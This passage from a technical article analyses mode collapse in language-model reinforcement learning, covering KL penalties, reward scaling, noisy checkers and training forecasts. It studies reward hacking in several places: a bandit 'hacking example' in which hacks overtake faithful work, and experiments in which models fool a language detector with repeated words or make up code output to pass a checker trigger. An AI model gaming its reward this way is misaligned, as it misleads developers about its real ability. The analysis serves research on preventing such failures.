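The post's alternative, action-conditioned TD error, replaces the shared baseline with q(a), a separate running estimate of the chosen arm's reward. (TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between a prediction and what follows it.) The error is 1 the first time "wedding" is chosen and 0.5 the first time "party" is chosen. After that both estimates are correct, all errors are zero, and the probability of "wedding" stays at e/(e + e^0.5) = 0.62, which the post gives as 0.63.

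The rule has a simple general solution. If each reward R moves the estimate by α(R − q(a)) and the logit by η(R − q(a)), every change in the logit is η/α times the change in the estimate. Adding up the changes gives

θ(a) = θ₀(a) + (η/α)(q(a) − q₀(a))

where the subscript 0 marks starting values. Noisy rewards make the logit fluctuate with the estimate, but their effects cannot pile up. If all estimates start equal and end at the true rewards, the policy ends at

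π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(η r(a)/α)

which is a softmax over rewards when the start is even. The baseline now depends on the arm drawn, so the average update no longer follows the gradient of V. An earlier algorithm, Q-Prop, also used action-dependent baselines, as a commenter on the post noted, but it added a term to cancel this bias because its purpose was to reduce variance.

The method limits concentration only if the rewards are on a suitable scale, because a finite difference between logits can still leave an arm with almost no probability. With η = α, rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Turner and Einhorn also consider wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. In their example, pizza earns 10, wireheading earns 100, and the policy starts with a 1% probability of choosing pizza. The post reports a final probability of about 0.02%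 for pizza, but its own rule gives about 10^−41.

### The prisoner's dilemma test

Einhorn tested the method on a three-layer transformer with a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward was 2 for defecting after cooperating, 0.5 for cooperating twice, -0.74 for defecting twice, and -1.76 for cooperating after defecting. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, alternating between the two moves was the best strategy.

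PPO learned to alternate almost immediately. With action-conditioned error, the model at first alternated with high probability, then drifted back towards a mixed strategy. Its behaviour differed between trials and was still changing after 10,000 epochs. Turner and Einhorn could not tell whether it would converge to a softmax over returns or to equal probabilities, though a run with other rewards made them think equal probabilities more likely. A policy that ends at equal probabilities keeps its variety by discarding what it learned from the rewards. The results also depended on details such as the loss used for the value estimates. A planned comparison on language models produced no results because the models did not learn the text adventure chosen for it.

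### The commenters' objections

One commenter replied that the baseline oscillates because its learning rate is fixed, and that the oscillation does not cause the collapse. Turner answered that the oscillation does cause it in this example, since the new rule converges with the same fixed rate. The two-armed formulas support the commenter's view. If the baseline equals V exactly, nothing oscillates, and "wedding" still gains 2π(1 − π)Δ per episode on average. The learner in the table gains about the same, because it switches words with probability 2π(1 − π) and each switch adds Δ = 0.5. The new rule converges because it has a different end point. A declining learning rate for the baseline, which Turner thought would probably help, would steady the baseline but not stop the growth.

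Another reply was that the learner explored poorly. A classic condition in reinforcement learning requires a learner to try every action infinitely often and to become greedy in the limit. Better exploration would help with the Chuck-E-Cheese phrase, but a learner that meets this condition still ends up writing "wedding" every time.

A harder objection is that near-certainty is sometimes desirable. One commenter compared ice cream with a slap in the face, and another compared saving a life (+10) with murder (−10). From an even start with η = α, the softmax rule gives murder a probability of 2 × 10^−9. It does worse on the second commenter's more practical case, in which shelving a box correctly earns 0.1 and possibly injuring a coworker earns −10. The robot would then choose the dangerous action about once in 24,000 decisions, which is far too often for a warehouse. Turner replied that reward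 shapes the computations inside a network and need not specify what is best. That may be true, but it does not make the robot safe. A softmax over rewards applies the same formula to the gap between two good answers and the gap between a good answer and a harmful one, so any setting that preserves variety among good answers also makes harmful ones more likely.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

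Language model training more often relies on a KL penalty. The formula for the best policy under it, already used for tied arms, comes from writing out both terms of the objective:

V − β KL(π‖π₀) = β Σ_a π(a) log[π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / π(a)]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all arms, and let π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z. The right-hand side is then

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is also the end point of action-conditioned error, with α/η in place of β. For an even reference and rewards of 1 and 0.5, the formula gives the following probabilities.

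| β | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | almost 1 | 2 × 10^−22 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, since every action keeps a positive probability. Every action also has a positive probability in the last row, yet no training run would ever draw the worse arm there. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the formula. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers about 10^43 times as likely as the other, if both are equally likely under the reference policy.

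Under the KL penalty, arms with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they have in the reference policy at every β, as in Dang and colleagues' result for REINFORCE, so the penalty also preserves any imbalance. If the reference policy uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Adding an entropy bonus of strength h to the KL penalty changes the ratio to (π₀(1)/π₀(2))^(β/(β + h)), which is closer to even. The bonus also moves probability towards every other string, including wrong answers.

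When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which arm comes out ahead. Two arms are equally likely at the optimum if

r(2) − r(1) = β log(π₀(1)/π₀(2))

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 tokens, where two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and the better one was rarer in the reference. According to the equation, the preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

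In the hacking example, faithful work starts with probability 0.25 and earns a reward of 0.8, while hacking starts with probability 0.05 and earns 1. The change comes at β = 0.2/log 5 ≈ 0.124.

| β | Hacking | Faithful work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Under the exact gradient alone, a favourable start only delayed hacking. With a penalty β above 0.124, faithful work stays more common than hacking no matter how long training lasts. But at β = 0.2 the model still hacks on a third of tasks, and a stronger penalty leaves more failures.

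Reversing the penalty to β KL(π₀‖π) changes the optimal probability of arm a to βπ₀(a)/(Λ − r(a)), where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, the better arm then gets probability 0.91 instead of 0.993. The worse arm's probability shrinks only in proportion to β, which helps preserve arms that are nearly as good as the best. But as with the original penalty, tied arms keep the ratio of probabilities they have under π₀.

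### When training collapses further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested tied arms on Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Most runs reached a reward near 1. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the original model already preferred.

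The formula explains why training did not even out the two answers. It does not explain the complete collapse, since the optimum keeps the original ratio, and it cannot explain any run that settled on 2. Sampling noise and the growth of head starts are more likely causes there, because a weak penalty corrects them slowly. Let L be the log of the ratio between two tied arms and L₀ its value in the reference. Once failures are gone, the exact gradient gives

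dL/dt = −2β π(1) π(2) (L − L₀)

When β = 0.001 and the policy is near an even split, a deviation takes a training time of about 2,000 to shrink to a third of its size. In the earlier example with two good arms, the policy cut its failures to 1% in a training time of only 66. The correction is even slower once one arm has become rare.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that the reference policy makes rare. It picks as its anchor z the good answer with the highest reference probability and replaces the reward of every good answer y with

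r(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π₀(y), so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The bonus is small, at 0.04 when β = 0.1 and the reference ratio is 3 to 2. In many MARA runs of the two-integer test, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often.

Gains on realistic tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions, using a reward model not used in training to score the answers. RLOO scored 1.28, GRPO 1.32, and the two versions of MARA 1.45 and 1.60. The number of distinct kinds of answer per question rose from about 3.9 with RLOO to between 4.1 and 4.6 with MARA, but MARA did not improve on either baseline in a measure of diversity in meaning.

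### Many optima for right-or-wrong grades

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when answers are graded 1 or 0, every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum average reward of 1, whether it repeats one answer or uses thousands. As β approaches zero, a KL penalty selects one of these policies, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Of the always-correct policies, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, −log A, where A is the base model's success rate.

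The order of the steps matters. At β = 0 the objective is indifferent between all fully correct policies, while at any β above zero it prefers the filtered model to the others, by an amount that shrinks with β. For positive β, the success rate at the optimum is

A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

A target success rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.46 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman recommends that developers specify the target success rate, because the same β leads to different success rates for different base models.

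A bandit with separate logits can represent the filtered model exactly. A language model may be unable to, so the objective must be used to compare imperfect policies. Dymetman compares two policies over five answers, three of them correct. One is right 93% of the time and closely follows the filtered model. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Calculating the objective for both shows that the second does better when β is below about 0.064, because its five-point lead in accuracy then outweighs its extra KL penalty.

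He also trained a tiny model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. An answer counts as correct if the first and last tokens match, but the model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, training by exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences in which all tokens are the same. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them.

Dymetman attributes this to the pressure for accuracy in a model that cannot represent the filtered policy. That explains why the model drops the six other correct sequences, but not why it then goes from three sequences to one. The model can use all three repeated sequences without making a mistake, and between two fully correct policies the objective favors the one closer to the base model, which here is the more varied one. The path of training is a better explanation for this last step. Dymetman found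 a similar collapse at small β in a model that could represent the filtered policy, and starting from a solution for a larger β substantially reduced it.

He prefers to minimise KL(p‖π) instead, where p is the filtered model, because this divergence grows large if π gives very little probability to an answer that p can produce. Minimising it would preserve the base model's ratios between the probabilities of correct answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that such methods need samples from the target, which are generally unavailable. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a developer can get these samples by sampling the base model and discarding the wrong answers, but on hard problems almost none would be left.

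### Dividing the reward by the arm's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, change the update so that popularity no longer helps an arm. They divide each reward by the current probability of the arm that earned it, and treat that probability as a fixed number when they take the gradient. The scaled reward r(a)/π(a) averages to S, the sum of all the arms' rewards, so the update for each logit is

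π(a) (r(a)/π(a) − S) = r(a) − π(a) S

This is zero when π(a) = r(a)/S, so each arm's probability is proportional to its reward. "Wedding" ends at ⅔ and "party" at ⅓, whatever their starting probabilities. For two tied arms, the log of their ratio now follows

dL/dt = −(π(1) − π(2)) S

Because of the minus sign, an arm's lead shrinks, whereas it would grow under the ordinary gradient. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the reward-proportional distribution from any starting point. The update equals S times the gradient that reduces KL(p‖π), where p is now the reward-proportional distribution, so the method is related to the one Dymetman favours. For right-or-wrong grades, however, it makes the correct arms equally likely instead of keeping the base model's ratios between them.

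The paper overstates the case against average reward. It calls collapse inevitable regardless of entropy or KL penalties, but the optimum under a KL penalty keeps tied arms in their original ratio. Its abstract also describes the log-ratio between two arms as changing linearly with their difference in reward. This is true for the natural gradient, but the paper's own theorem includes the factor π(a), which makes the late stages of concentration very slow.

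Making each arm's probability proportional to its reward also has drawbacks. A hundred arms that earn 0.1 each would together get ten times the probability of a single arm that earns 1. Adding a constant to all rewards changes the final probabilities, although it doesn't change V's optimum. The first problem disappears when right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, because wrong answers then get no probability.

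IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates each outcome's probability by its share of the group and then runs GRPO on the scaled rewards. In the earlier group of eight, with four failures, three answers from arm 1 and one from arm 2, the estimates are 3/8 for arm 1 and 1/8 for arm 2.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the group | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary reward per answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
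| Sum of advantages | +1.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Scaled reward per answer | 2.67 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum of advantages after scaling | +2 | +6 | −8 |

The sums don't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With ordinary rewards, arm 1 gains on arm 2, and scaling the rewards reverses this.

The correction works only for arms that appear in the group. Suppose failure has probability 0.5, one good arm 0.49 and another 0.01. About 92% of groups of eight contain no answer from the rare arm, and in nearly all of those the common arm extends its lead as before. These gains outweigh the corrections in the other 8%, so the lead still grows on average. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same outcome. If all eight answers count as different, every share is ⅛, all rewards grow by the same factor, and the update is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

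### Tests on reasoning and molecules

In one test, Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of the head start by using a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, where 35 paths led to the first and 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training but ended up going almost only to the first. IPS-GRPO kept visiting both about equally often, although it still settled on a few paths to each.

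The language model experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid answers. The tasks are to propose causal graphs that fit a set of interventions, block structures that fit a view from above, and logical formulas that fit a set of observations. The experiments measured the percentage of valid answers that a trained Gemma-3 4B found over repeated sampling. They also tested FlowRL, which trains a model towards a distribution based on reward.

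| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method because a program can tell whether two answers are equivalent. The gains also depend on the settings. The result for causal graphs is the best of fifteen combinations of group size and minimum share, which stops rare outcomes from getting extreme rewards. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO found 17.6%, barely more than GRPO.

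The evidence from molecule design is weaker. Sinha and colleagues replaced the learning rule in REINVENT, an established method for generating candidate drugs, and counted the distinct molecules that scored above a threshold. On a task that rewards binding strength and ease of synthesis, the count at a threshold of 0.80 rose from 5,695 to 7,371. On a stricter task that allows only certain reactions, it rose from 1 to 1,478.

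GX-Chen and colleagues had tested unmodified REINVENT on the same two reward functions, and it found 5,433 molecules on the stricter task. It needed about 1,400 evaluations to find the first 100, while Sinha and colleagues' REINVENT baseline had not found 100 after 5,000. That baseline was therefore unusually weak, and the apparent thousandfold gain is weak evidence for inverse probability scaling. On the first task, Sinha and colleagues' 7,371 molecules exceed the 6,569 that GX-Chen and colleagues found with REINVENT and the 6,834 they found with MARA. Sinha and colleagues did not report a run with plain GRPO on either task, so some of that gain may come from GRPO itself, especially if each batch contains few repeated molecules for the scaling to affect.

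## A checker that makes mistakes

In the models so far, apart from the hacking example, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Real checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. It cites another in which language models acting as judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

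### The gap between two acceptance rates

Suppose a checker accepts correct answers at rate TPR (the true positive rate) and incorrect ones at rate FPR (the false positive rate), whatever else the answer contains. Accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, so these rates are the average rewards of the two kinds of arm. The gap between them is

J = TPR − FPR

which statisticians call Youden's index and use to rate diagnostic tests. If p is the total probability of incorrect answers, the average reward V is TPR − Jp. Every correct arm then has an advantage of Jp and every incorrect arm one of −J(1 − p). A perfect checker would give p and −(1 − p), so the errors multiply every push of the exact gradient by J and change nothing else. The table gives three examples with one correct and one incorrect arm, starting from even odds.

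| Accepts correct | Accepts incorrect | J | Result | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 99% correct at t = 77 | rises from 0.55 to 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | no change on average | stays at 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 99% incorrect at t = 270 | rises from 0.50 to 0.60 |

With a perfect checker, the policy would reach 99% correct at t = 54. Under the second checker, a sampling learner's policy still changes, because the learner reinforces whatever the checker happened to accept, and over a long run the policy can move far towards either arm. Under the third checker, the reward rises while the policy chooses the correct arm less often.

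### What GRPO's division changes

Rad and colleagues analyze the same bandit for GRPO with large groups. The checker accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all answers, so the standard deviation of the grades is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Dividing the advantages by σ gives Jp/σ for a correct answer and −J(1 − p)/σ for an incorrect one, a difference of J/σ. The sign of J still determines the direction of learning, but the speed now depends on σ, which the checker's errors also change.

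With a perfect checker, σ is close to zero at the start and end of training, which speeds up learning at those points. Checker errors remove much of this benefit. The table compares a perfect checker with the one that accepts 0.9 of correct answers and 0.2 of wrong ones.

| Time from ½ to a correct share of | Exact gradient, perfect | Exact gradient, J = 0.7 | GRPO, perfect | GRPO, J = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
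| 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 77 | 9.8 | 26 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 723 | 31.6 | 221 |

The errors slow the exact gradient by a constant factor of 1.4 and GRPO by a factor that grows from 1.5 to 7. Rad and colleagues prove more generally that, late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² if the checker has no false negatives, and only as 1/t if it has some. Their rule of thumb that training with a checker with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps therefore fits the exact gradient better than GRPO.

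False negatives mainly do harm late in training. If a checker rejects 10% of correct answers, σ is still 0.3 for a perfect model, and 57% of groups of eight answers contain both accepted and rejected ones. These groups push the policy at random between equally correct methods, whereas a perfect checker would leave it unchanged. Early in training, false positives are the larger problem. If only 1% of answers are correct, J/σ is about 10 for a perfect checker but 1.7 for one that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones.

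### Correct answers compete, wrong answers even out

With several kinds of correct and incorrect answer, Rad and colleagues split the policy into three parts: the total share p of incorrect answers, the share c(i) of each correct kind among the correct answers, and the share d(j) of each incorrect kind among the incorrect ones. Let C be the sum of the squares of the c(i) and D the sum of the squares of the d(j). The GRPO flow is then

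dp/dt = −(J/σ) p²(1 − p)² (C + D)

dc(i)/dt = (J/σ) p(1 − p) c(i) (c(i) − C)

dd(j)/dt = −(J/σ) p(1 − p) d(j) (d(j) − D)

J can lead to three outcomes:

- If J is positive, the policy learns. The share of wrong answers falls towards zero, the correct kind that started out most common takes over, and the wrong kinds become equally likely.
- If J is zero, the flow stops and only sampling noise moves the policy.
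- If J is negative, the policy learns the wrong answers. All the signs reverse, so the most common wrong kind takes over while the correct kinds even out as they disappear.

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels J/σ, so at any given accuracy, a noisy checker with positive J leaves the same mix of correct methods as a perfect one. The speed of learning still depends on how probability is spread among the correct methods and among the incorrect ones, because C + D affects how fast p falls. This sum is 2 with one method on each side and 0.2 with ten equally likely methods on each side, which makes learning ten times slower at the same p. The two-armed bandit therefore gives the right direction in general, but the right speed only when one method dominates on each side.

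A KL penalty keeps the policy from reaching either extreme. The best policy under the penalty has odds of a correct answer equal to the starting odds times exp(J/β). With the third checker and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 50% correct would settle at 12%. The penalty limits the harm from a misleading checker but cannot make the model better than it was at the start.

### The test on programming problems

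Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and trained for 1,410 steps (two passes through the problems). They graded each answer with unit tests, then flipped grades at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, on which the model scored about 12.8% before this training.

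The last column of the table is a rough check on speed. Its values come from the two-armed flow, treating all the problems as a single problem, with the training time chosen to match the result for the perfect checker.

| J | Accepts correct | Accepts incorrect | Accuracy after training | Two-armed flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% | matched |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | 16.3% |
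| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | 12.4% |

As predicted, accuracy rose clearly when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and fell when J was negative. The flow also explains why the two checkers with J = 0.3 gave different results. The early stage is the better explanation of this difference, because the model was wrong most of the time and false positives slow GRPO most when the model is usually wrong. Rad and colleagues instead cite the late-stage rates, but those favour the checker without false negatives, which did worse.

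However, the flow greatly underestimates the collapse at J = −0.1, predicting a loss of less than half a point when the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers. Answers that ran past the length limit received no reward, which would have lowered J further. The runs also stopped long before accuracy levelled off, so they don't establish that noisy and perfect checkers lead to the same final accuracy.

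### A wrong answer that always passes

All of this assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts every correct answer and rejects most wrong ones, but always accepts one kind of wrong answer, called the trick. The trick and the correct answer then tie for the top reward, so by the earlier result for tied arms, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead.

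| | Correct answer ahead | Trick ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of the correct answer | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Starting probability of the trick | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Starting probability of other wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| J at the start | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Correct answers once the checker rejects 0.1% | 95% | 5% |

The two starting values of J are almost the same, and both would predict success if the errors were random. Measuring J again during training would not help either. In the second column, J stays positive throughout because the checker never rejects a correct answer and always rejects some wrong ones, yet accuracy rises to about a quarter and then falls to 5%. Rad and colleagues note that acceptance rates can drift, and say that their equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment. Under the natural gradient, which leaves the ratio between tied arms unchanged,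 the current J would give the right direction even here.

Adding false negatives makes the trick the best arm. If the checker accepts only 80% of correct answers, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, as in the hacking example. From the same starting point, J is 0.73 at first, and the policy still eventually concentrates on the trick.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added errors of their choosing to the grades. They used DAPO with four answers per problem. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 0.2 to 0.9 in 500 steps.

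Random errors and systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The bandit model fits this result, because when one kind of correct answer is rejected, probability can still concentrate on the others.

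Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true value, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below that of the clean run. Accuracy also levelled off when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", but it fell almost to zero when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, but with "python" they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output.

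Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by the average true advantage of answers that contain the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse when they were associated with wrong answers and to a plateau when they were associated with correct ones. The plateau begins once every answer passes, because groups with equal grades produce no update. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded away, as a trick that starts far behind the correct answer does in the bandit.

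A checker with fewer errors sometimes led to a worse result. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value, instead of both, removes half of the false positives, but the models finished training with lower accuracy, especially OLMo. This is probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate when trained with the one-sided checker.

Using the perfect checker on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays but did not prevent the collapse. Preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step. In the bandit, one step in ten would eventually be enough, because a trick that fails every tenth time earns 0.9 on average, while a correct answer earns 1. But 500 steps may be too few for correct answers to recover once they have become rare.

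### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors, both of which require J to be positive. The backward correction replaces the grade R with

(R − FPR)/J

For the checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. A correct answer averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0, so the corrected reward matches the true reward on average. When J is small, dividing by it makes the updates very noisy.

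The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. It multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by a weight, which is 1 − TPR (here +0.1) if the checker accepts the answer and −TPR (here −0.9) if it rejects it. The weight then averages 0 for correct answers and −J for incorrect ones, so the average update is J times the average update with a perfect checker.

In the bandit, both corrections are choices of baseline, so neither changes which arm the average update favours. The backward correction subtracts 0.2 from the grade and divides the learning rate by 0.7. The forward correction subtracts 0.9, which makes its weights almost the same as Weighted-REINFORCE's +0.1 and −1. Weighted-REINFORCE did well in an earlier comparison that had no deliberate errors in the grades.

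Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's usual standardisation cancels both corrections when grades are 1 or 0, so they feed the corrected values directly into the update. Their comparisons with ordinary GRPO therefore change both the baseline and the scaling, and some of the gain may be unrelated to checker errors.

The gains were large in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The checker accepted 20% of incorrect answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The uncorrected result is hard to reconcile with the bandit, because the model got worse even though J was at least 0.35 for every format.

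With a real rule-based checker, the gains were smaller. A small language model re-examined about a tenth of the rejected answers. This recovered some correct answers and gave a running estimate of the checker's false negative rate. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With re-examination | With forward correction as well |
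|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the plain rule-based result. Pass@8 improved for two of the four models and fell slightly for the other two.

An independent test was less favourable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Even with the true error rates, the forward correction did no better than plain GRPO across the benchmarks. All the methods they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean data.

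A wrong reference answer is a trick in the sense used above, because the checker rejects the correct answer and always accepts a particular wrong one. The corrected reward rises with the grade, so the wrong answer still gets the highest reward, whatever estimate of the average error rate is used. Zhu and Kang took their wrong references from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily find them. When every reference was wrong, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward as it did when the references were correct.

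They found the same weakness with ordinary human errors. In a sample of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries, they had to correct 372 of the reference queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected one. With the forward correction, they were still 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

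## Predicting language model training

Choosing a bandit that matches a finished training run is easier than forecasting a new run, because a forecast can use only what a developer can measure before training starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes such forecasts for a large language model. Reflection built the model, chose the graders and ran the tests, so all of this evidence comes from the developer.

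### Behaviours as arms

Reflection made Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, by combining separately trained models. The forecasts concern one of these, the "alignment teacher", which Reflection trained with SFT and then GRPO to be safe, accurate, helpful and good at following instructions.

Reflection found that the model's behaviour after SFT helped predict its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behaviour was. It therefore based its forecasts on two measurements. The first, π, is the share of answers that show the behaviour after SFT. The second, g, is the behaviour's selective advantage, which is how far its average reward exceeds that of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations.

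Each batch changes the behaviour's logit by

Δθ = κη π Ā

where Ā is the average normalised advantage of answers with the behaviour, and κη is a single constant for the whole training recipe. This is the bandit's push, with a behaviour as the arm. With only two arms, the behaviour and everything else, Ā is g(1 − π). The logit of the alternatives falls by as much as the behaviour's logit rises, so the log-odds L = log(π/(1 − π)) follow

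dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

where t counts batches. Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor π(1 − π) makes rare behaviours slow to change, as under the ordinary policy gradient. The table applies Reflection's equation to a run in which κη times the number of batches is 10.

| Share of answers after SFT | Share after training, g = +0.5 | Share after training, g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
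| 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | 87% | 13% |

If a grader mildly favours a bad habit, training triples the habit's frequency when it starts in 10% of answers, but hardly changes it when it starts in 1%. Cleaning the SFT data can therefore protect a model from the habit for the length of a run. Good behaviours that start out rare are also slow to grow. Reflection's model seldom declined to answer questions it could not answer correctly, so Reflection added SFT examples, about two thirds of them abstentions, to make abstaining common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

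The forecast treats g as fixed, but g depends on how a behaviour compares with the alternatives, which change during training. In the hacking example, faithful work starts with a positive g because it earns a reward of 0.8 while all other answers average 0.07. By t = 100 most of the other answers are hacks and their average is 0.88, so the g of faithful work is negative, and a forecast from the first step would not predict that hacks take over.

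### One constant and 318 runs

For the reward R, Reflection uses a second equation:

dR/dt = κη σ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The reward rises quickly while answers to the same prompt earn different rewards, and stops rising once they all earn the same reward. Reflection describes this limit as the pass@k ceiling, because a model gets no signal from a prompt if all its samples fail.

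Reflection fitted κη on one completed run and reused that value for the others. It measured everything else from a few dozen graded groups before reinforcement learning began. Across 318 runs, the predicted gain in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gain, which corresponds to 62% of the variation in a linear fit. Predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone had a correlation of 0.46, which corresponds to 21%.

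This correlation is good evidence that the spread of rewards after SFT helps predict which components will improve most. It is weaker evidence that the predicted gains are the right size, because doubling every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged. All the runs came from one company, and a different training recipe would need its own constant.

The two equations do not quite agree. If answers earn 1 or 0 and the behaviour is success, then σ_R = √(π(1 − π)) and g = 1/σ_R. The behaviour equation then gives dR/dt = 2κησ_R³, while the reward equation gives κησ_R, which is twice as fast at a success rate of ½ and about 50 times as fast at 1%. The reward equation matches the natural gradient, and the behaviour equation matches the ordinary gradient with separate logits. Reflection uses the same constant in both. Rare successes may grow faster in a network than separate logits would allow,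 because reinforcing one correct answer also raises similar ones, but Reflection does not test this.

### Forecasts of misbehaviour

Reflection also used the behaviour equation to predict whether misbehaviours would spread or decline under different reward functions. It reports that the predictions were accurate, and it used them to design filters and reward changes against habits such as rigid templates and unnecessary markdown.

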